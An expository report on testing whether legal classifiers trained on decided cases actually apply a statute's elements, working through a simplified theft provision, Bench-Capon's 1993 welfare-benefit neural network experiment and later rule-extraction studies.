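# Checking whether a trained legal classifier applies the elements of the statute

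## Statutory elements and what a trained model learns

A legal classifier is a model trained on cases that courts or officials have already decided. It assigns an outcome to a new case, such as "eligible" or "not eligible" for a benefit claim. The model learns from patterns in past outcomes rather than from the statute itself, and those patterns may not match the statute's rules. A classifier can therefore agree with the courts in nearly every case and yet give no weight to a condition that the statute requires, or give weight to a fact that the statute makes irrelevant. AI and law researchers have looked for ways to detect this since at least 1993, when Trevor Bench-Capon trained neural networks on invented claims for a welfare benefit.

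### "And", "or" and "unless"

A statutory rule has the form "if certain things are true of a case, a legal consequence follows." *Chain of Logic* (Servantez, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) describes the if-part as a set of conditions, which lawyers call elements, joined by "and" and "or". One of its examples is the American rule that a court has power over a defendant if the defendant is domiciled in the state, or if the defendant has sufficient contacts with the state and the claim arises out of those contacts. This rule has the form A or (B and C). Someone who correctly decides whether A, B and C are true can still get the answer wrong by putting the "or" in the wrong place.

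The English law of theft makes a convenient running example. Under section 1 of the Theft Act 1968, a thief is someone who dishonestly appropriates another person's property and means to deprive that person of it permanently, and five further sections explain the terms of this definition. A cut-down version is easier to work with:

> A person commits theft if he takes property that another person owns or possesses, the property is worth at least £50, and he intends to deprive the other of it permanently, unless he believes that he has a legal right to it.

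That makes three elements and one defence. The £50 is an invention, there because so many statutes turn on a number; the Act's own definition has no minimum value. The defence comes from section 2, where a belief in a legal right stops the taking from being dishonest. Write O for another person's ownership, P for another person's possession, V for a value of £50 or more, I for the intention and R for the belief in a right, and the provision becomes:

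Theft = (O or P) and V and I and not R

"And" makes each element necessary, so the charge fails if any one is missing, while "or" requires only one of the alternatives. "Unless" is harder to interpret. On the plainest reading, "A, unless B" means "if not B, then A". *When logic lays down the law* (2018) sets out this reading but warns that the word is ambiguous. The reading captures only half of what a statutory defence does, because it implies guilt when the belief the defence depends on is absent but leaves guilt undecided when the belief is present, whereas the defence would rule guilt out.

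Lawsky (2018), in *A Logic for Statutes*, argued that standard logic is a poor model of at least some statutory reasoning because that reasoning is defeasible, meaning that a conclusion holds until further information defeats it. In *When Law is Code*, a Jotwell review of her later work, Grimmelmann (2024) sums up the typical provision as a "when", a "then" and an "unless", and adds that exceptions have their own exceptions. For example, American tax law allows a deduction for interest payments but not for personal ones, unless they are mortgage payments.

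A statutory element is one condition that a statute sets for a legal consequence. For the purpose of checking a model, an exception is also an element, a condition that must be absent. Real provisions fit this definition, but seldom neatly. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023) presents the Dutch rules on compensation for unlawful acts as five conditions over ten yes-or-no facts. One of those facts, the breach of a statutory duty, appears in two of the five conditions, so anyone who varies one of those two conditions has to check the other as well.

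### What training does, and what accuracy measures

Training starts from decided cases, each reduced to its facts and its outcome. The facts may be entries in a table (value: £120; belief in a right: no) or the text of the case. To train a neural network, a program computes an outcome for each case from its facts and a large set of internal numbers, compares it with the recorded outcome, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. After many rounds, this produces the model's decision logic, a procedure that turns facts into outcomes. The program never compares this procedure with the statute.

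Much of the literature uses the word "rationale" instead. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) use it to mean the knowledge structure that can justify a decision, such as the rule behind it. They want systems to make correct decisions that also rest on a sound rationale. Researchers in language processing also use the word for a highlighted passage of text, which is a good reason to avoid it.

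Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out cases. They set some decided cases aside before training, run the finished model on them, and count the share in which its output agrees with the record. This figure is a fair estimate of how often the model would agree with the record in further cases of the same kind. But because it counts every case equally, it can be high even if the model ignores an element that decides few cases. Suppose there are 1,000 held-out theft cases, and 500 are thefts. Suppose also that in 490 of the others the charge fails on ownership and possession, value or intention, and that in the remaining 10 it fails only because of the defence. A model that applies "(O or P) and V and I" and ignores the defence gets 990 cases right, an accuracy of 99%. In the first version of the 1993 welfare data, as Steging and colleagues recount, four of the six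 conditions were likewise enough to classify 98.95% of the cases correctly.

If we add a sixth fact, whether the taker hoped to gain, to the five theft facts, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. If the decided cases contain only 40 of them, then 2²⁴ different rules, nearly 17 million, agree with every decided case but differ from one another on the remaining 24 combinations. At most one of these rules matches the statute in all 64. More cases help only if they supply missing combinations, and some combinations may rarely be prosecuted. For example, a prosecutor who sees that the accused honestly thought the bicycle was his own is likely to drop the charge, so the cases that would teach a model about this defence may hardly ever reach a court.

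Many learning methods favour simpler patterns, so training does not pick among those 17 million rules at random. This gives little assurance that the model will learn the defence, because the rule without the defence is simpler than the rule with it.

### Kinds of mismatch

A mismatch is any difference between a model's decision logic and the statutory elements, whether or not it changes the outcome in the tested cases. When it does change the outcome, the error is over-inclusive if the model outputs "theft" for a case that is not theft under the statute, and under-inclusive if the model outputs "not theft" for a case that is. Each row below departs from the theft provision in only one respect, and any fact not mentioned in a row favours conviction.

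| Mismatch | What the model has learned | A case that exposes it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element ignored | Intention makes no difference | A neighbour takes a £200 mower, meaning to return it on Sunday | Over-inclusive |
| Threshold in the wrong place | The value must be at least £80 | A man takes a £60 jacket for good | Under-inclusive |
| Elements combined wrongly | Another person must own *and* possess the thing | A man takes his own £300 watch from the repairer, knowing that he has no right to it until he pays | Under-inclusive |
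| Exception missed | Belief in a right makes no difference | A woman rides off on a £100 bicycle that she wrongly thinks is hers | Over-inclusive |
| Irrelevant fact used | The taker must hope to gain | A man throws a rival's £90 vase into a river out of spite | Under-inclusive |
| Stand-in used for an element | Keeping the thing for more than a week replaces intention | A thief whom the police catch within the hour; a borrower who is slow to return a drill | Under-inclusive; over-inclusive |

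The direction of a model's errors is a clue to how it misapplies the statute. Dropping a condition joined by "and", or dropping an exception, can only widen the rule, so every resulting error is over-inclusive. Dropping one of two alternatives joined by "or" can only narrow the rule, so the resulting errors are under-inclusive. A misplaced threshold can cause either kind of error, depending on which side of the correct value it falls. The two kinds of error also harm different people. In theft, over-inclusion marks an innocent person as a thief. In a benefit scheme, over-inclusion pays someone who does not qualify, and under-inclusion turns away someone who does.

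Whether a fact is legally relevant depends on the provision being applied. Section 1(2) of the Theft Act 1968 makes it immaterial whether the taker acted with a view to gain, so a commercial purpose is irrelevant when someone takes a watch. But under section 4(3), a person who picks wild mushrooms on someone else's land does not steal them unless he does it for reward or for sale. Some facts are also forbidden. The ethnicity of the accused, for example, is not an element of the offence, and a court would be wrong to consider it at all.

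Stand-ins are probably the hardest to recognise. Courts cannot see an intention, so they infer it from conduct, and keeping a drill for a month is good evidence. There is a mismatch when the model treats this evidence as if it were the element itself, so that no other fact about the taker's intention can outweigh it. The model's predictions are still correct as long as keeping goods for a long time coincides with dishonesty in the data. Such a pattern, which predicts the outcome in the available data without being a legal reason for it, is called a shortcut. Researchers dispute whether a mismatch matters if it changes few or no outcomes.

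### Outcome, decision logic and explanation

Suppose a woman takes a bicycle worth £40 from a shared hallway, believing it is hers. Under the provision, this is not theft for two separate reasons: the bicycle is worth too little, and her belief gives her a defence. A classifier that has not learned the defence still outputs "not theft", based on the bicycle's value alone.

The classifier reaches the right outcome for the woman who took a bicycle she believed was hers, but its decision logic does not match the elements of theft. It returns "not theft" because the bicycle was worth less than £50, so it would get the case wrong if a woman made the same mistake with a bicycle worth £100. The explanation "not theft, because she believed that the bicycle was hers" is correct as law but false as a report of what the model did, since her belief played no part in the output. The explanation "not theft,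 because the value was below £50" would be true of the model, though a lawyer might well find it less satisfying.

Even the first of these questions is ambiguous, since "right" can mean agreement with the record or agreement with the statute, and the two differ when officials make mistakes. Steging and colleagues mention that real decisions on welfare benefits often have a high error rate. A model that reproduces such a record perfectly will also reproduce its mistakes.

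In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two standard terms for the quality of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. The explanation about the woman's belief is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst of all. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that an offender will reoffend, together with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

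Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement therefore has no place in measuring faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. A lawyer can certify that an explanation states good law, which is worth knowing, but this shows that the explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model reached its output.

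It is unclear how to measure faithfulness. An explanation simplifies the model's reasoning, so it will differ from that reasoning on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness rather than labeling explanations faithful or unfaithful. Existing tests also rest on assumptions, one of which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Even if this holds over all possible inputs, it doesn't help with a finite set of decided cases, where millions of different rules can give the same results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with results that can vary across tasks and models.

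### Open texture

All of this assumes that someone can tell whether an element holds. They usually can for "worth at least £50". The intention to deprive permanently is clear enough when a man sells his neighbour's mower, but much less clear when he borrows a football season ticket and returns it after the last match. Under section 6 of the Theft Act 1968, a borrowing can count, but only if its period and circumstances make it equivalent to an outright taking, and the section sets no fixed length for that period.

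A legal term has open texture when its wording does not settle whether it applies to some cases. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann coined the phrase in 1945, and the legal theorist H. L. A. Hart made the idea famous in law. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart wrote that such terms have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases, which someone has to decide because logical deduction cannot supply the answer.

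Some provisions have a much larger penumbra than others. *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives deadlines, tax computations and eligibility rules as likely examples of determinate provisions. Words like "reasonable" and "fair" are at the other extreme. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), legislators use them deliberately to give courts discretion, and nobody can break them down into well-defined factors. The claim that nobody can do so seems too strong for terms with a long history of litigation. On Hart's account, as *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) presents it, past decisions show how to resolve a new dispute on the same issue, so precedent supplies much of what the wording leaves out.

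A classifier trained on decided cases may learn how courts have interpreted an element. Suppose that courts treat a borrowed ticket as stolen if it has no value left when it is returned, and that a model gives weight to the value of an item on its return. That value is irrelevant under the bare wording of the statute, but the model is applying the law as set out in the precedents. A checker whose list of elements comes only from the statute's text would wrongly report a mismatch. For a kind of borrowing that no court has considered, someone must decide what the element means before anyone can call the model's output over-inclusive or under-inclusive.

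## The 1993 experiment with a welfare benefit

In the early 1990s, neural networks seemed to offer a way to handle open texture without analysing the contested term, because a network would learn what the term meant from cases that officials had already decided. Bench-Capon tested this idea in *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993). He asked whether a network could classify cases well with only past cases to guide it, whether its decision logic would prove acceptable on inspection, and whether anyone could derive the rules of the domain from it.

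### A statute with known answers

Bench-Capon invented the statute for his experiment. With a real provision of unclear meaning, he could not have said whether a network had learned the right rule, because nobody knew what the right rule was. An invented statute also let him generate as many cases as he needed, with whatever mix of facts he chose. His statute grants pensioners a benefit towards the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital, on six conditions:

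| Condition | Requirement | Facts involved |
|---|---|---|
| Age | At least 60 for a woman, 65 for a man | Age; sex |
| Contributions | Paid in at least four of the last five contribution years | Five yes-or-no entries |
| Spouse | The claimant is married to the patient | One yes-or-no entry |
| Absence | The claimant is not absent from the UK | One yes-or-no entry |
| Capital | No more than £3,000 | An amount |
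| Distance | Hospital within 50 miles for an in-patient, beyond 50 miles for an out-patient | Distance; type of patient |

He chose conditions of kinds typical of legislation. Some are simple yes-or-no requirements and one is a threshold. The contributions condition depends on the number of contribution years, so no single year is essential. Sex matters only for claimants between 60 and 65. The distance condition is the oddest, because distance and patient status matter only in combination. A hospital 70 miles away defeats a claim if the patient is an in-patient but supports it if the patient is an out-patient.

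These conditions are completely precise, which is strange in an experiment about open texture. Bench-Capon answered that the problem looks open-textured to anyone who does not know the conditions. He also blurred the cut-offs in further runs and reported broadly identical results, though he gave no figures.

Twelve facts decide a claim. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant "noise" facts, because part of the appeal of neural networks was that a developer could feed in every available fact without knowing which ones mattered. A program then generated 2,400 training cases. Half met all six conditions. The other 1,200 fell into six groups of 200, one for each condition, and every case in a group failed that group's condition. The program filled in the remaining facts at random, so most of these cases failed other conditions as well.

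Bench-Capon trained three neural networks, with one, two and three hidden layers. Each passed numbers from 64 input nodes through its hidden layers to an output node, where 1 stood for entitlement and 0 for no entitlement. On 2,000 new cases from the same program, the networks scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% respectively. He found these results very encouraging, and possibly good enough even for a legal application.

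### Varying age with everything else in order

To test how the networks used age, Bench-Capon built cases that met the other five conditions and varied the claimant's age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, once for men and once for women. Only the age condition can fail in these cases, so any change in the output must come from age or sex. An element test set is a set of cases like this, in which every element but one holds and the outcome depends on that one alone. A network that had learned the statute would output 0 for women under 60 and men under 65, and 1 for everyone else.

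The networks with one and two hidden layers gave a nearly constant output close to 1 whatever the claimant's age or sex, so even small children counted as old enough for a pensioner's benefit. In the network with three hidden layers, the output rose with age, but far too early, and the gap between men and women was 15 years instead of five. This network also had the lowest accuracy, so choosing by accuracy would have ruled out the only network in which age made any difference.

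Bench-Capon then varied the distance to the hospital, for in-patients and for out-patients. The output of all three networks stayed close to 1 at every distance, as if every claimant met the distance condition. The networks therefore err by accepting claimants who fail it.

### How four conditions can give 99%

Bench-Capon's explanation is that a case that fails on one condition has usually failed on another as well. Suppose that a network checks only whether the claimant is the patient's spouse and treats the other five conditions as met. It correctly rejects the 200 cases designed to fail on that condition. If each of the other 1,000 ineligible cases has an even chance of failing on it by accident, the network rejects 500 of those too, which makes 700 out of 1,200. The same reasoning covers networks that check more:

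| Conditions checked | Rejected by design | Rejected by accident | Total of 1,200 | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 700 (58.3%) | 500 |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 (83.3%) | 200 |
| 3 | 600 | 525 | 1,125 (93.8%) | 75 |
| 4 | 800 | 375 | 1,175 (97.9%) | 25 |

A network that checks *k* conditions misses 200 × (6 − *k*) ÷ 2ᵏ cases. There are 200 × (6 − *k*) cases designed to fail on a condition the network does not check, and each has one chance in 2ᵏ of meeting all the conditions it does check. The network also accepts all 1,200 eligible claimants, because the statute requires every condition it checks. With four conditions it therefore gets 2,375 of the 2,400 cases right, or about 98.96%, which is in the middle of the scores that Bench-Capon observed.

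This arithmetic also suggests why the networks did not learn the missing conditions during training. Once a network has learned the other four conditions, only about 25 of the 2,400 training cases still produce an error. That leaves few errors from which to learn the age and distance conditions, which are also two of the more complicated ones.

The even chances are a simplification. When Steging and colleagues rebuilt the data in 2021, they published a range of values for each fact, and these ranges allow a closer calculation that neither paper makes. Five yes-or-no contribution years have 32 combinations, six of which contain at least four paid years, so random values meet the contributions condition with a probability of 6/32, or 0.1875. The spouse and absence conditions each hold half the time. Capital runs from 0 to £10,000, so it is within the limit about 30% of the time. The probability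 that random values meet all four conditions is:

0.1875 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.014

That is about 1.4%, compared with 6.25% under Bench-Capon's even chances. A network that applied these four conditions perfectly but ignored age and distance would misclassify only about six of the 400 cases designed to fail on age or distance, for an accuracy of about 99.8%. If each ineligible claimant failed on exactly one condition, the same network would misclassify all 400, and its accuracy would be 83.3%.

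The 1993 program may not have worked this way. *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (Možina, Žabkar and colleagues, 2006) describes the data as if the program had decided at random, separately for each remaining condition, whether a case met it. That method would fit Bench-Capon's even chances better than the 2021 ranges do. Under either method, a network can ignore a third of the statute and lose at most about one percentage point of accuracy.

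Bench-Capon tested his explanation by running the networks on new cases in which each ineligible claimant failed only one condition. Their accuracy fell to 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%. He took this as support for his analysis. Accuracy did fall as expected, but by more than two missing conditions can explain. If half the test cases were eligible, as in the 2021 version, a network that ignored only age and distance would have scored 83.3%, and one that ignored three conditions would have scored 75%. The networks may have ignored a third condition or applied several of the others too loosely. The published curves for these networks cover only age and distance, so the cause remains unknown.

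### Training on cases that fail once

Bench-Capon next retrained the networks on a tailored training set. It again contained 1,200 eligible and 1,200 ineligible claimants, but each ineligible claimant now failed only one condition. A network could no longer use excess capital to reject a claimant who was also too young, so it had to use age to correctly classify the 200 claimants who failed on that condition.

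The network with three hidden layers never converged, meaning that training never brought its outputs close enough to the correct ones. Its performance never rose much above 80%, and Bench-Capon does not explain why. The other two did well:

| Hidden layers | Training set | Accuracy on original test | Accuracy on single-failure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Original | 99.25% | 72.25% |
| One | Tailored | 99.25% | 97.91% |
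| Two | Original | 98.90% | 76.67% |
| Two | Tailored | 99.00% | 98.08% |

The network with one hidden layer ignored age and distance before retraining but used both, at least roughly, afterwards. It scored 99.25% on the original test both times, so someone who had only those test cases would have had no reason to prefer the retrained version.

The retrained network's output rose steeply with age, and it rose five years later for men than for women, as the statute requires. But the thresholds were about 45 for women and 50 for men, both 15 years too low. For in-patients, the distance curve changed at almost exactly the right place. For out-patients, it changed too early, so the network already accepted claims at 40 miles. Bench-Capon called the new decision logic "much more acceptable, if still imperfect".

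A network can set an age threshold 15 years too low and still score 98% on cases that fail only one condition. Neither paper does this calculation, but it can be done from the 2021 value ranges. If ages are spread evenly, about a quarter of the women under 60 are between 45 and 59, and slightly less than a quarter of the men under 65 are between 50 and 64. That is about 48 of the 200 cases that fail on age, and 48 errors in 2,400 cases lower accuracy by two percentage points. Because a misplaced threshold affects only the cases between the wrong value and the right one, an overall score can hide it even when the test cases are well designed, but the curve reveals it. More data helped with this particular fault in the 2021 replication, where networks trained on 50,000 tailored cases put both age thresholds in the right place.

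### Reading rules off an inverted network

So far Bench-Capon had used his knowledge of the statute to decide which facts to vary. He also wanted to know whether someone without that knowledge could recover the rules. The raw weights gave no indication that sex mattered more than some of the noise facts. He therefore swapped the network's inputs and outputs, and trained it to produce the 64 facts from the outcome.

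He expected an output of about 0.5 for each fact that had nothing to do with entitlement, and most of those facts had one. He then ranked all the facts by how far their outputs were from 0.5, and ten of the top twelve were facts that the statute uses. The right-hand column of this table, which is not from his paper, gives the average value of each fact among eligible claimants on the 2021 ranges, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

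| Fact | Output of the inverted network | Average among eligible claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 0.995 | 1 |
| Absent | 0.016 | 0 |
| Five contribution years | 0.797 to 0.920 | 0.83 |
| Capital | 0.118 | 0.15 |
| Age | 0.779 | 0.81 |
| Noise 8 | 0.776 | 0.5 |
| Noise 16 | 0.720 | 0.5 |
| Sex (male = 1) | 0.354 | 0.5 |
| In-patient | 0.409 | 0.5 |
| Distance | 0.56 | 0.5 |

The two columns are close for most of the facts that matter because the inverted network has only one input, the outcome. For "entitled", it can therefore give only one value for each fact, and the value that minimizes its errors is the average or something near it.

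The method could not reveal the distance condition because eligible claimants visiting in-patients live near the hospital and those visiting out-patients live far from it. Their average distance is therefore in the middle of the range, as it would be if distance were irrelevant. The same goes for the type of patient. Bench-Capon saw that the two facts can take any value, provided they occur in the right combination. In this report's terms, the condition is a pure interaction, so a list that scores one fact at a time cannot show it. Možina and colleagues point out that it has essentially the form of "exclusive or", a pattern that has always been difficult for machine learning, and they concede that the condition may be somewhat contrived.

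Two noise facts ranked above sex, and Bench-Capon suspected a spurious correlation. Chance alone would rarely move an average so far from 0.5 across 1,200 eligible cases, so the program may have given these facts high values in all cases, eligible or not, which would make 0.5 the wrong baseline for them. The two facts have names in the later paper, "registered" and "score". An investigator who had never read the statute might easily believe that a claimant had to be registered.

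Even a correct ranking would leave most of the rule unknown. Bench-Capon could estimate the capital limit by drawing a curve, but he saw no clear way to discover which facts to combine, or how. He also tried a published technique for extracting rules, but it did not connect the facts either. Later researchers used other learning methods to induce explicit rules from the same data.

Bench-Capon does not discuss a further problem with inversion. The inverted network learns from the cases and their recorded outcomes, not from the classifier's outputs, so its ranking describes associations in the data. It ranks age as important because eligible claimants are old, and it would do so even if the classifier ignored age, as two of his original networks did. Inversion may suggest hypotheses about the statute, but it cannot show whether a particular classifier applies the statute.

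### How close real claims come to the boundary

The experiment does not show how often a network trained on real cases would ignore a condition and still score well. That depends on whether real claims resemble the original training set, in which most failures have several causes, or the tailored one.

Bench-Capon thought that real claims might resemble the tailored set. People seldom claim a benefit unless they have some chance of getting it, so those who fail should tend to fail on one or two conditions, and by a small margin. This argument assumes that claimants have some understanding of the rules. He called the assumption plausible but warned against relying on it.

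The argument also implies that the better claimants understand a condition, the fewer of them will fail on it. Like the theft charges that prosecutors drop, claims by 30-year-olds for a pensioner's benefit would hardly appear in the data. Clustering near the boundary would help a network learn conditions that claimants often misjudge, such as a contribution record, but might leave it with nothing from which to learn the conditions that everyone knows.

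Mistakes in the record make this worse. Bench-Capon's 1993 data contained no wrong decisions, but his much later essay *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law* cites research suggesting that officials applying a Dutch social assistance law got more than 20% of decisions wrong, and a British parliamentary report that put the error rate for Disability Living Allowance at 50%. He also observes that legal disputes arise at the boundaries of concepts. If officials err most often in close cases, which seems likely, the cases that should show where a threshold lies are also the least reliable.

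Hunter (1996), in *Commercialising Legal Neural Networks*, objected to any use of invented cases. He argued that a developer who generates cases from a rule only gets a network that simulates a rule-based system, and he listed Bench-Capon's experiment among those that relied entirely on hypothetical cases. His objection is sensible when the goal is to predict what judges will do. It is weaker against Bench-Capon's experiment, which needed a known rule in order to test whether a network would recover it. Hunter's point does limit what we can infer from the scores about real claims, where officials disagree and the law changes.

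### Judging a network without the statute

Bench-Capon concluded that a network's decision logic can be evaluated only with independent knowledge of the domain. His results support this. The networks scored about equally well on cases like those they had been trained on, whichever training set he used, so he could not tell from their scores which decision logic was better. The tests that distinguished them relied on his knowledge of the statute. He compared men with women of the same age because he knew that sex changes the pension age. He could build the tailored training set only because he knew all six conditions and could make claimants fail on one condition at a time. Without that knowledge, he wrote, there would be no way of telling that the four conditions the networks had found "were not in fact the whole story".

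Aikenhead (1996), in *The Uses and Abuses of Neural Networks in Law*, raised a difficulty for this conclusion. Some legal theorists hold that judges do not state all the reasons for their decisions. On that view, if a network gives weight to a fact that no lawyer would have expected, that weight may reflect something true about how courts decide. He argued that whether developers treat such a fact as a discovery or a technical fault depends on their theory of law.

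Bench-Capon faced no such choice with his data, because he knew that the noise facts had played no part in the outcomes. With real cases, part of the question can be tested without legal knowledge, because a chance correlation should disappear in a fresh sample of cases, whereas a real habit of the officials should persist. But a persistent habit may still be unlawful. If officials did favour registered claimants, we could learn only from the statute that registration was not a condition.

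Bench-Capon's conclusion is less discouraging for a checker who has a statute than it was for his own question, which concerned terms whose conditions nobody could list. Someone who checks a classifier against an age limit or a capital limit can read the requirement in the text and build the test cases from it. This requires the labour that neural networks were supposed to save. As Bench-Capon noted, once people use their understanding of the law to design the cases and judge the results, the work begins to resemble building a conventional rule-based system.

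## Extracting rules and comparing them with the statute, 1995 to 2009

Bench-Capon's inverted network ranked facts one at a time, so it could not show how they combine. A more direct check is to extract explicit rules, such as "if the capital exceeds £3,000, refuse the claim", and compare them with the statute. Between 2000 and 2006, three groups of researchers extracted such rules from the welfare-benefit data. Because they all worked on the same six conditions, we can compare what their methods recovered.

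### Where the rules come from

A learning program can derive rules from decided cases. CN2, the rule learner that Možina and colleagues used, searches for a combination of facts that nearly always occurs with one outcome. It records that combination as a rule, sets aside the cases the rule accounts for, and repeats the search on the remaining cases until none are left. The resulting rules are the classifier, so reading them shows its whole decision logic.

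A neural network contains no readable rules, so the checker has to build a readable substitute. She runs the network on many cases, invented if necessary, and trains a rule learner on the network's outputs instead of the officials' decisions. She can learn about the network by comparing the resulting rules with the statute only if the rules behave like the network, so she must also measure how often the rules and the network agree.

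Measuring how often extracted rules agree with a network has the same weakness as measuring accuracy. The 1993 networks that ignored age and distance agreed with the statute on about 99% of ordinary cases. A rule learner could therefore produce the statute itself as a "substitute" for one of these networks and still agree with it on about 99% of those cases. Testing both on claims that fail only one condition would reveal the difference between the rules and the network.

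In the 1990s, researchers wanted extracted rules mainly to explain a network's output to users. Aikenhead listed three alternatives to extracting rules: show the factors that counted for and against the result, show the training cases, or have a separate system explain the result afterwards. For the third, he pointed to theoretical work on Split Up, John Zeleznikow and Andrew Stranieri's family law project. Johnston and Governatori (2003), in *Induction of Defeasible Logic Theories in the Legal Domain*, wrote that neural network projects like Split Up often achieve high accuracy but are extremely difficult to explain or verify. A separate system's explanation does not solve that problem, because that system may have no access to the network's decision logic.

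Aikenhead accepted a rule such as "whenever X, Y and Z were present, this result followed" as an explanation, but he doubted that it could justify a decision, except to someone who thinks past practice is enough. This is not a problem for someone checking a classifier, because she uses the rule only to describe what the model does and takes the standard for judging it from the statute.

### Matching rules with elements

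Možina and colleagues ran CN2 on 70% of the 2,400 benefit cases. It produced six grounds for refusing a claim:

1. The claimant's capital is above £2,900.
2. The claimant is 59 or younger.
3. The claimant is absent from the UK.
4. The claimant is not the patient's spouse.
5. The claimant did not pay contributions in year 2 or in year 4.
6. The claimant is older than 89.

These rules classified 99% of the remaining cases correctly. To compare them with the statute, the checker first pairs each rule with the element it seems to express. She then lists the elements that no rule expresses, which here include the whole distance condition and the higher age limit for men. She also lists the rules that have no basis in the statute, such as the sixth. Finally, she looks for claims that would be decided differently under the rules and under the statute. In the table below, every fact not mentioned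 favours the claimant, and a claim succeeds under the rules unless it is refused under at least one of the six.

| Element | Extracted rule | A claim that exposes the difference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 60 for women, 65 for men | Refuse at 59 or younger | A man of 62 | Over-inclusive |
| Contributions in four of five years | Refuse if years 2 and 4 are both unpaid | A woman who paid only in year 2 | Over-inclusive |
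| Married to the patient | The same | None | None |
| Not absent from the UK | The same | None | None |
| Capital up to £3,000 | Refuse above £2,900 | A man with £2,950 | Under-inclusive |
| In-patient near, out-patient far | None | A woman whose husband is an in-patient 200 miles away | Over-inclusive |
| None | Refuse above 89 | A man of 92 visiting his wife | Under-inclusive |

A program can do the last step exhaustively. Ages matter only by which side of a cut-off in the rules or the statute they fall on, so four age bands are enough, and capital similarly needs three. Together with the other facts, these bands make 12,288 possible combinations. The extracted rules grant 384 of them, of which the statute grants only 36 and denies 348. The rules also deny 84 combinations that the statute grants, so the two disagree on 432 in total. The paper does not make this calculation.

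These counts do not predict how often the rules would go wrong in practice, because some combinations are much more common than others.

### Conditions that came back and conditions that did not

*An Experiment in Discovering Association Rules in the Legal Domain* (Bench-Capon, Coenen and Leng, 2000), the earliest of the three studies, used a technique developed to find products that supermarket shoppers tend to buy together. An association rule links a set of facts to an outcome, and its confidence is the share of cases with those facts that also have the outcome. The link may be a coincidence, or the facts may stand in for others that affect the outcome. Ivkovic, Yearwood and Stranieri (2002) mined data on real applicants for legal aid in *Discovering interesting association rules from legal databases* and warned that the associations were not necessarily causal.

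Bench-Capon and his co-authors took 1,200 benefit cases and left out the noise facts. Their program accepted only yes-or-no facts, so they split capital and distance at thresholds they already knew and divided age into three bands. The program did not discover these thresholds. A developer who doesn't know the threshold can use many narrow bands, as in Split Up.

The program found two grounds for refusal with 100% confidence. All 91 claimants under 60 were refused, as were all 46 who lived too far from an in-patient. The program could not produce the rule "refuse if the claimant is not a spouse", because it linked only facts that were present. The authors suggested adding a second column for each fact to record its absence.

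The program also found rules for granting a claim. One covers women between 60 and 65 who paid contributions in years 1, 2 and 4, met the spouse, absence and capital conditions, and lived beyond the distance limit. All 20 such women in the data were entitled, and the authors call the rule valid. It misstates the law because it requires only three years of contributions and does not require the patient to be an out-patient. The data contained no woman who fitted the rule but failed the statute on either point.

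Rules with slightly lower confidence were more informative. One rule for claimants over 65 held in 43 of 45 cases, and the two exceptions failed only because an in-patient was too far away. Several rules about men between 60 and 65 held in only 10 of 13 cases, because the researchers had deliberately put men of exactly 65, who qualify, in the wrong age band. When they looked up the three exceptions, they could see the true age limit.

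Johnston and Governatori chose defeasible logic, in which a stronger rule overrides a weaker one. In their example, the law presumes innocence, evidence overrides the presumption, and an alibi overrides the evidence. This suits statutes that contain "unless". Their program, HeRO, starts with no rules and repeatedly adds whichever rule most increases the number of correctly decided cases. From the benefit cases, it learned to grant every claim unless the claimant was not married to the patient, was absent, was under 60 or had more than £3,000, or a rule about in-patients and distance applied.

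This theory was 99.8% accurate, although it lacked the contributions condition and the higher age limit for men. On data in which each ineligible claimant fails only one condition, HeRO was 82% accurate. Johnston and Governatori attributed the lower accuracy to the contributions condition, which takes ten separate rules to express, one for each pair of unpaid years. Their computers could not search exhaustively for rules of that kind.

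The distance rule in their paper refuses people who live a *short* distance from an in-patient, which is the reverse of the statute. This is probably a labelling mistake, because about half of the eligible claimants live near an in-patient, and a program that refused them could not have reached 99.8%. Možina and colleagues reprint the rule as a refusal of people who live *far* from an out-patient, also the reverse of the statute, and they give the capital limit in the same theory as 300 instead of 3,000. A checker who relied on the printed rules would report mismatches that the program may never have had. Running the program on a single in-patient claim would show whether it actually reverses the distance rule.

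### Arguments about single cases

Možina and colleagues wanted to improve on CN2's six rules with as little help from an expert as possible. In their method, argument-based machine learning, an expert explains the outcomes of a few cases, and the program must learn rules that use those explanations. Their toy example has three loan applicants. The bank approved two blond applicants and refused a grey-haired one, so "approve if blond" fits all three cases. If the expert says that the bank approved Mrs Brown, one of the blond applicants, because she is rich, the program must find a rule that covers her and includes wealth as a condition.

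To choose a case for the expert, the researchers repeatedly trained the program on part of the training data and tested it on the rest. The expert explained the case that the program misclassified most often, and the cycle repeated. The first explanation was that a claimant had not paid contributions in years 1, 4 and 5. After seven explanations, the program made no more errors in these internal tests. Its 11 rules classified 719 of the 720 held-out cases correctly.

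The rules now included both parts of the distance condition, with a cut-off of 735 instead of the true value of 750. The rule against claimants over 89 disappeared once the expert had explained a refusal based on distance. That rule had perhaps accounted for some of the distance refusals.

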